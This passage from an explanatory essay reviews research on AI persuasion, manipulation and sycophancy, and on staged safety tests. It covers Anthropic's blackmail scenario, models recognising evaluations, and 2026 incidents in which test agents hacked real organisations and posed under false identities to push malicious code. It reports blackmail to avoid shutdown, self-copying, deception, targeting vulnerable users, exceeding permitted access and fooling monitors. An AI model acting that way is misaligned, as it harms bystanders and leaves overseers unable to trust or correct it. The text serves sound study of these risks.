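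The evidence that the models won people over by lying is poor. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to make up information, it persuaded people no better. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also compared all their conditions and found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since someone who has to produce 25 pieces of evidence in ten minutes will probably run out of good ones.

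### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is better at persuasion than a skilled person. In four experiments, 6,923 people each chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers didn't tell them which. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for policies, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

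| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

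The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000, but still lost to the AI. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 debaters and survey participants, nobody scored higher than the AI's average.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

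Slowing the AI down made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also found the slower AI more human, but this didn't make up for the lost material. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write, which is a more ordinary skill than people tend to imagine is at work in the AI-box games.

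The chat software probably added to that advantage. It blocked pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could have written much faster. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results may not apply to a friend or a family doctor, and they don't cover face-to-face conversation.

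People were very bad at noticing when their partner told them something false. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether the person felt that their partner had lied or made things up. They were judging claims as they arrived in a quick chat, though, and checking a claim against another source might have helped them, as it helped the man with the medicine leaflet.

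The fourth experiment measured donations. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and both they and the AI asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Real donations are better evidence than ratings on a scale, but the bonus was only a pound that the researchers had just given people, who might guard their savings more carefully.

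### How many people change their minds, and for how long

An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everybody moved by 10 points. It could also mean that 10 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the other 90 stayed where they were.

In the first of the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect of about 10 points. If we assume for simplicity that people switch either completely or not at all, about 10 people in 100 changed their answer because of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues asked again a month later and found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, so about 4 of those 10 would still hold their new opinion.

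In the 2026 experiments, 48 of every 100 people who opposed a policy before talking to an AI supported it afterwards. Human persuaders won over between 24 and 34 of every 100, depending on the group. The difference between the AI and the humans is more informative than the 48 alone, because some of these people might have switched after any conversation. People often give a slightly different answer when asked twice, and somebody just below the middle of the scale can cross it by moving a few points.

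In September 2026, about ten months later for most participants, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If people either switch completely or don't move, the AI changed the minds of about 13 people in 100, and about 2 of those 13 still held their new view at the follow-up. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four or five months later.

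Nobody knows why the effects faded. People forget arguments, and during those months the participants also read the news and talked to friends whom the AI didn't influence. A person in a full vat would have no such outside contact, so we can't infer from the fading how long the effects would last if the AI also controlled what people heard afterwards.

Two people in 100 could still decide a close referendum if a campaign reached every voter. That would be difficult. The researchers paid people to take part, and the policy conversations lasted about 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long, and the campaign's opponents could have a chatbot too. But many people talk to an assistant every day for other reasons, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of daily nudges in the same direction add up or wear off.

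### Separating manipulation from persuasion

In all these figures, a model gets the same score whether it changes someone's mind with a correct statistic or by frightening her. To assess manipulation, researchers also have to look at how the model changed her mind.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure harmful manipulation by language models. Like the usual definition of manipulation, theirs depends on whether the influence informs a person's reasoning or bypasses it. They measure separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

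The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India. They considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers put them into three groups. One group read cards that argued for one side. Another talked to Gemini 3 Pro, Google's language model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over and instructions not to deceive them or invent information. The last group talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but instructions to use manipulative techniques.

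To measure the attempts, a second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups
- making the person doubt their surroundings
- making the person doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of these techniques in 30.3 percent of the replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of the replies from the model that had a goal but no such instructions.

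In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the version told to manipulate people and the other one. The comparison between the two versions is probably the most useful one in the work of Akbulut and colleagues, because both argued for a side and the main difference was the instruction to manipulate. In the conversations about supplements, the manipulative version got more people to reverse their preference. In those about investments, it was better at strengthening opinions people already held, but no better at reversing them.

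People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to be persuaded where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. These are only correlations, since a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already refusing.

The list of techniques doesn't quite match Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer appeals to fear, but she also gives him an excellent reason to stop. A calmly stated, made-up statistic may not fit any of the eight categories, although misrepresenting information is manipulation under their definition. Most of the inaccurate claims in the political experiments were of this kind, so counting techniques might have missed them. A better measure would combine the list with fact-checking.

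Akbulut and colleagues also had to mislead their participants, though everyone learned the truth at the end. They invented the charities, funds and supplements, and they didn't let people leave the browser window during the session, in case someone looked up a charity and found that it didn't exist. The researchers controlled a small part of what each person could find out, a little like the controller of a vat, though a participant with a phone could still have checked.

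The ban on manipulative AI in the EU's AI Act depends on significant harm, which the researchers couldn't ethically cause. An experiment like this can show that a model uses manipulative techniques and that people change their behaviour, but someone would still have to argue that the same behaviour would cause significant harm outside the experiment.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In the persuasion experiments, the model's task was to convince people of something they might not have believed. A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them.

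Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 language models approved of what users had done about 50 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every one of these posts, the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. (The forum's readers are not the final authority on right and wrong, and they may be harsher than a friend would be.)

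The researchers then tested how this agreement affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply from an AI that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to flatter some participants and not others.

People who had talked to the flattering chatbot about their own quarrel felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. These differences were larger in the imaginary quarrels, at about 2 points and 1.5 points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In that version, the models' extra approval was 49 percent.

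Everyone in the live experiment talked to one chatbot or the other, so no comparison group thought about the quarrel alone. Part of the difference may therefore come from the less flattering chatbot making people more willing to apologise, rather than the flattering one making them less willing. Straight after the chat, Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, but they didn't check what people later did. Nobody heard the other side of the real quarrels, so some of the people who felt they were in the right may well have been.

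The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A woman who has argued with her brother could get an accurate account of her own reasons without being reminded of his. She would come away more certain, though she had learned nothing new about him.

Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers use these preferences to train the next model, they could encourage it to flatter users.

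### How approval comes to reward flattery

A company can end up with a flattering chatbot without wanting one. Developers often train chatbots on people's approval, which works roughly like this:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same message.
2. People choose the answer they prefer, or users click a thumbs-up.
3. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will approve of other answers.
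4. They adjust the chatbot so that it gives answers with high predicted approval more often.

If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to predict that approval. The chatbot then agrees with users more often, whether or not they are right.

Even a small preference can have a large effect. Developers usually try to raise predicted approval without letting the chatbot move too far from how it behaved before. In an idealised version of this training, the probability of giving answer $y$ to message $x$ changes from $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ to

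$$\pi(y \mid x) \ \propto\ \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the predicted approval and $\lambda$ is how strongly the developers hold the chatbot to its old behaviour. Suppose a man asks whether it was wrong to miss his sister's wedding for a football match. Predicted approval is 0.6 for an honest answer and 0.7 for a flattering one, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The odds of flattery are then multiplied by

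$$e^{(0.7-0.6)/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4.$$

Training can turn a slight preference into a habit. In an invented example, a chatbot that flattered a user 20 percent of the time before training would do so about 65 percent of the time afterward.

For this to happen, the chatbot only has to give the answers that training made more likely. It doesn't need to want anything or have a plan for the man. The result is still bad for him if he needed to hear that he should apologise.

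A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently based on what they write. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

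A made-up example shows why training might favour this. Of 1,000 users, 20 are vulnerable. Honest answers get approval from 60 percent of all users. Manipulative answers get approval from 90 percent of the vulnerable users but only 20 percent of the others, who notice the manipulation and dislike it.

| What the chatbot does | Approval from 20 vulnerable users | Approval from 980 others | Total |
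|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Manipulates everyone | 18 | 196 | 214 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable | 18 | 588 | 606 |

Manipulating only the vulnerable users earns the most thumbs-up, by a margin of six. It is also hard to detect. A tester who examined conversations with 50 random users would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. Average ratings would rise slightly.

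Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so it remains unclear whether real people reward a chatbot in the same way. Cheng and colleagues later answered part of this question by testing real people, who preferred the answers that flattered them. The problem has also appeared in a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering.

In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 real conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. Some open models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made them 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was an unintended side effect of selecting for persuasion, just as flattery can be a side effect of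 selecting for approval. The method also made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Developers can try to prevent flattery by asking raters to reward corrections, or by having another AI model check each reply for flattery before it counts as good. But raters and models can penalise only the flattery they detect. If a user describes a quarrel with their brother, for example, a reply that leaves out the brother's side may just look kind.

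### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most of these experiments involved only one or a few conversations, but people who rely on a chatbot for company may talk to it every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who talked to a chatbot every day for four weeks. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, whose product they were testing.

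The researchers asked every participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Some people typed, some spoke with a version that had a neutral voice, and others spoke with one that had a warmer, more expressive voice. Within each group, they told some people to discuss personal matters, gave others impersonal topics, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning something close to compulsive use.

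After allowing for how long people used the chatbot, those who had either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. The differences were tiny. The largest, for dependence with the warm voice, was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. These results don't fit easily with the simple claim that friendly chatbots draw people away from their friends.

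Loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. But every participant had a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

The most worrying result is that the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. But people chose how long to talk. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may become lonelier and also spend more time with the chatbot, without the chatbot having made him lonely. Lonely people may also use the chatbot more and see less of their friends as a result. An experiment that randomly assigned people to ten minutes or an hour a day would help to separate these explanations.

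The heaviest user in the trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, and most participants barely exceeded the five minutes asked of them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who get most of their news, advice and company from one system. None of the experiments tested that situation, and it would be hard to do so ethically because researchers would have to cut people off from the friends and newspapers that might correct the chatbot.

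## Tests of AI models in simulated environments

Testers can isolate an AI model far more completely than researchers could ethically isolate a person. They can write every email the model reads, invent the company it works for and decide what happens when it issues a command. This puts the model in the position of the brain in the jar, with the testers as its controllers. They mostly do this to learn how a model would use real power before anyone gives it that power.

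Some AI researchers would also like to use the "brain in a jar" scenario as a safeguard. If an AI could never be sure that it had left a simulated test, it might behave well everywhere.

### Keeping an AI unsure whether its world is real

One proposal is to train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times. By the time it reaches the real world, it will have mistaken a simulation for reality more than once. If it then sees a chance to take control away from people, it may suspect that these people are simulated too and that its real makers are watching. People would be using the same kind of doubt on the AI that Armstrong's boxed AI used to threaten its gatekeeper.

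The plan's success depends on what the AI stands to gain. Suppose it would gain 100 by misbehaving in the real world, on whatever scale it values things. If it misbehaves in a test, its developers catch it and retrain it, which costs it 10. Behaving well gets it nothing either way. If $p$ is the probability it gives to being in a test, its expected gain from misbehaving is

$$100(1-p) - 10p = 100 - 110p,$$

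which is positive unless $p$ is more than $100/110$, or about 91 percent. An AI that thought it was probably in a test, but only 80 percent sure, would still misbehave. In general, with a gain of $G$ and a loss of $L$, it holds back only if

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

A prize of 10,000 would raise the threshold to 99.9 percent. Developers can't offset much of this by increasing the loss, because deleting the AI is about the worst they can do to it, while control of the world might have almost unlimited value to it. If they caught only half the misbehaviour in their tests, the average loss would be 5, and the original threshold would rise from 91 to about 95 percent.

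Testers could instead run a great many tests. Suppose 99 of every 100 situations of some kind are tests, and an AI behaves well only if it thinks the odds that it is in a test are at least 10 to 1. If it can't tell tests from real situations, it will put the odds at 99 to 1 and behave. But if it notices a detail that is ten times as likely in the real world as in a test, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, and this one fairly good clue is enough to make it misbehave despite all the tests.

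Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to find much better clues than that. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, they point out that the real world is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. It contains evolved primates who could have built an AI, and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The world of a game such as Minecraft contains neither. The AI could also make a brilliant stock trade and watch the market over the next day. Its keepers could easily fake a billion stupid trades in response, but not a billion trades by people thinking about what it had done.

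This doesn't contradict the result of Rosas and colleagues, which covers only a vat that gives the right response to everything the agent might do. Testers may be able to build such a vat for an AI that can only read and edit twenty files, but they can't build one for an AI that can trade on every stock exchange. The safeguard would therefore be weakest for the most powerful AI systems.

A superintelligence might still wonder whether somebody was simulating the whole universe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would have no particular reason to think the simulators wanted it to be nice to humans.

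In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes that developers instil in an AI a "Simulation Theology", the belief that the universe is a simulation whose purpose is to train humanity. The AI would believe that harming people would spoil the project and make the simulation's creator more likely to shut everything down, including the AI. Habdank takes the idea from research on people with psychopathic traits, who reportedly behave better if they believe in a God who sees and punishes everything. He offers it as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that the theology is true.

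Even in people, belief may not cause the difference, since those who hold a strict faith often also have a congregation watching them. The bigger problem is that the AI would have to keep believing a story its developers chose because it was useful. An AI clever enough to need this restraint might well ask what evidence there was for the story.

### An AI that thinks nothing is real

These plans are meant for an AI that would like to do harm and is afraid of getting caught. Consider instead an AI that would rather not hurt anybody but is keen to finish its task. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to it whether or not the world is real, and the harm this would do to real people counts as 1,000. It goes ahead if

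$$1 > 1000(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > 0.999.$$

If a model is completely sure that it is in a test, it multiplies the harm an action would cause by a zero probability that the situation is real. Making the harm a million times worse therefore wouldn't change its decision.

Developers who taught their models to suspect that any world might be fake could therefore restrain a scheming AI but remove the restraint on a well-meaning one. It would be better to teach models to treat people as real whenever they might be, much as a careful person treats every gun as loaded.

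### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known staged tests come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Researchers put a language model in charge of email at a fictional company and let it send messages without human approval. In the main version, they gave it the goal of advancing American industrial competitiveness. Emails in its inbox showed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair.

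Most of the models threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers had not suggested blackmail to the models, but had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time, and these rates are not estimates of how often email assistants blackmail people in real use.

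In a further experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was in a test.

The natural explanation is that the model behaved better when it thought somebody was checking. But the researchers didn't control which runs the model took for real, so whatever inclined it towards blackmail in a particular run might also have inclined it to treat the situation as real. Either way, the 55.1 percent is more worrying than the overall average, since a model in actual use would presumably take most situations for real.

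### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test, right or wrong, evaluation awareness. It can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that the figures for Claude Opus 4 reflect cause and effect, and that it recognises 20 percent of tests. The blackmail rate in testing would then be

$$0.8 \times 55.1 + 0.2 \times 6.5 \approx 45 \text{ percent}.$$

If the next version recognised 80 percent of tests, the overall blackmail rate would fall to about 16 percent. Its developers might take this as an improvement, although the model would be as likely as before to blackmail somebody it thought was real.

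Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and in one experimental run the rate of such remarks rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers also found that making models more aware of the test reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests, though it is hard to say how much.

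These counts cover only what a model writes down. A model's written reasoning before it acts doesn't always include everything that affects what it does, so a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. A model could also mention tests more often only because training had made its reasoning wordier.

Companies now discuss such findings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* notes that, according to the card for OpenAI's GPT-5, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. Cards from 2026 report that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business simulation, after earlier calling the practice unethical, and that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials in ways that Anthropic calls reckless.

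This earlier work did not prepare Anthropic for what it found that summer. Its testers had worried mainly about models that behave well because they recognise a test, and had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality.

### Three models on the real internet

Anthropic checked 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In each test, the model had to find a secret piece of text on another machine in an invented scenario. Its instructions stated that everything was simulated and that it had no internet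 access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

This reverses the brain in a vat scenario. The models had left the simulation, but their controllers mistakenly believed they were still in it and had told them so.

| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
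| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, according to its written reasoning | Continued until the session ran out |
| An internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet, and later a real company | Stopped after recognising the company |

In the simplest case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its invented target. The model recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack the company, and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

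Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, where 15 outside systems ran it, and then got into a security company's database. Early on, it wrote that one website "smells like the REAL internet" and that a real attack would not be okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. A model's training data ends some time before its release, so the correct date can seem to be in the future.

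In July, Anthropic took this reasoning at face value and wrote that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation. It described all three incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Mythos 5 had believed and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the model's own account.

Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reading of the evidence was biased. The comparison is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the copies saw each result without the context of the exercise. A model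 that has been told its environment is simulated should need stronger evidence to conclude that it is real.

In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the test from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. In 88 percent of replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from about 11 percent. It still took actions outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time, as often as before. If it had been going ahead because it thought nothing was real, it should have done so less often once it had doubts.

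Its answers to questions also shifted suspiciously. When Anthropic paused replays and asked about real-world harm, the model admitted that harm was possible 27 percent of the time if it thought its answer was a private note, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent, or less. At that point it was only trying to open an account, and it promised to stop if things looked too real. But even a 1 percent chance is far too high if the next steps could hurt people. With the values used earlier, 1 for finishing the task and 1,000 for the harm, the expected harm would be 10 times the value of the task.

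Mythos 5 did respond, however, when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet. The model always gave up its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a network's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools can produce made-up output, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

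The model seems to have favored whichever interpretation let it continue, as people also do, and it stopped only after a plain statement of the facts. It probably wasn't lying about a settled belief that it was on the real internet.

When its target went offline, the internal research model reasoned at length about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a sealed copy. It then broke into systems that it took for other competitors' targets, and stopped when it noticed a real company's name. In July, Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign about its newest model.

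It may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would still have only a 43 percent chance of stopping within a hundred actions, since

$$1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 0.43.$$

If the chances weren't independent, the model might never stop. Instructions from Anthropic that let the model end a broken task without penalty were a simpler change and worked much better. With them, the model always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This suggests that the lack of a way to give up was part of the problem. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among runs that its first search had missed. In it, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort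 its task.

Reminders helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, but 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that models' own recent actions come to outweigh older instructions.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that relies only on the model's description of the world has much the same problem as the owner of the SmartVault. Other safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products would have blocked the attack, but the testers had switched them off to see what the model could do.

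Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. These results therefore can't show what they would do if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

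### False identities in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools and show what they could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses this difference from Anthropic's own incidents, in which the connection was a mistake.

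In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of these actions came from one long effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The proportion of runs affected is therefore not a reliable estimate of the underlying rate of such behaviour.

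In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by volunteers who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted the code under a false identity. When somebody objected, it created a second identity to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code, and it pressed a real maintainer to approve the change. It also got past several technical limits on its actions. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

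The agent in this case kept up its deception for many hours, whereas GPT-4's lie to a TaskRabbit worker about having poor eyesight was one sentence long. It also used one false person to support another, which gave the maintainer a fake second opinion, as the controller of a full vat would. But it controlled only two participants in a public discussion, and another person had already tested some of its code in isolation and warned the maintainers about it.

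AISI isn't certain what the agent thought was going on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes some of the agent's reasoning, in which it thought the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. An AI in this position can do harm without thinking that the whole world is fake, if it thinks that the people it is dealing with are part of the test.

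The set-up also pushed the agent towards breaking the rules. In some runs, including this one, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when their instructions worked.

Anthropic and AISI published further analyses of this run in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic replayed the run many times without real internet access. When the replays started from an early point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when the edits showed that the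 developers were real.

This fits the earlier incidents, in which outside evidence that a target was real had little effect by itself, but a plain statement of this early enough in the model's own reasoning had a large effect. In replays where Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement about the situation, the model always stopped if the statement called the situation real and never stopped if it called it simulated. The main weakness therefore seems to be in concluding from the evidence that a situation is real.

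Bot Mutiny also describes AISI's finding that the model often gave incorrect reasons for thinking that its target was simulated, but never gave incorrect reasons for thinking that it was real. AISI thinks this could be motivated reasoning but can't confirm it. An honest reasoner who starts out fairly sure that they are in an exercise would also tend to err in that direction, though perhaps not every time.

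Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays, but they also wrote more often that they might be in a test. AISI can't tell whether they behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised a replay.

### The argument over staged tests

Many critics think that tests like the blackmail scenario produce the behaviour they are supposed to discover. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an essay from April 2026, re-examines the transcripts of two famous cases. One is the TaskRabbit story, which Schneider used as evidence that AI systems can deceive. The testers told GPT-4 to hire a human, though people often tell the story as if the model had thought of this itself. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown, passed on its messages, and reminded it that it couldn't solve the puzzles when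 it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the bad eyesight, but the essay considers this unsurprising, since the internet is full of complaints about how hard these puzzles are for people who can't see well.

In the other case, from Apollo Research, a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton presented this as a sign that such systems want to survive. But the testers had told the chatbot that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that described the planned replacement and how the chatbot could copy itself.

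Hinton replies that any sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this a very old argument and a poor description of how intelligence works. If you ask somebody to get you a cup of coffee, they don't start gathering all the world's resources to make sure nobody can stop them.

The incidents at Anthropic and AISI, which came to light after the essay was published, support part of its argument. Neither organization found any sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the models were trying to finish the exercise, not to survive. But the essay also concludes that we needn't fear AI systems tricking people to avoid shutdown and take over unless somebody tells them to. AISI told its agent only to break into a test network, and persistence at that task was enough to lead it to invent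 people and deceive a stranger. Mitchell herself allows for this when she warns that a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role.

Critics also suspect AI companies of advertising how powerful their products are. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* says this charge is harder to make against a government institute such as AISI. AISI may be quicker to see dangers because its job is to find them, but its report would be a poor advertisement, since it attributes some of what happened to the institute's own choices.

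Holden Karnofsky makes the opposite complaint, that tests may be too reassuring. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines developers who change how they train an AI and then catch it deceiving them less often. The change may have made the AI more honest, or it may have made it better at deceiving them or at judging when it would get caught. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years because he hid his doping well.

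Karnofsky adds a problem that cleverer tests may not solve. Developers can watch how an AI behaves while they have power over it, but they can't safely give it the chance to take over to see what it does. He compares this to King Lear, whose daughters were loving while he was deciding who would get his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in emissions tests and on the road, and Karnofsky suspects that regulators found this out partly by testing them on the road. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI were somewhat like an accidental road test, but an imperfect one, because they showed how models behave in the real world when they have reason to think it's a test, not when they know it isn't.

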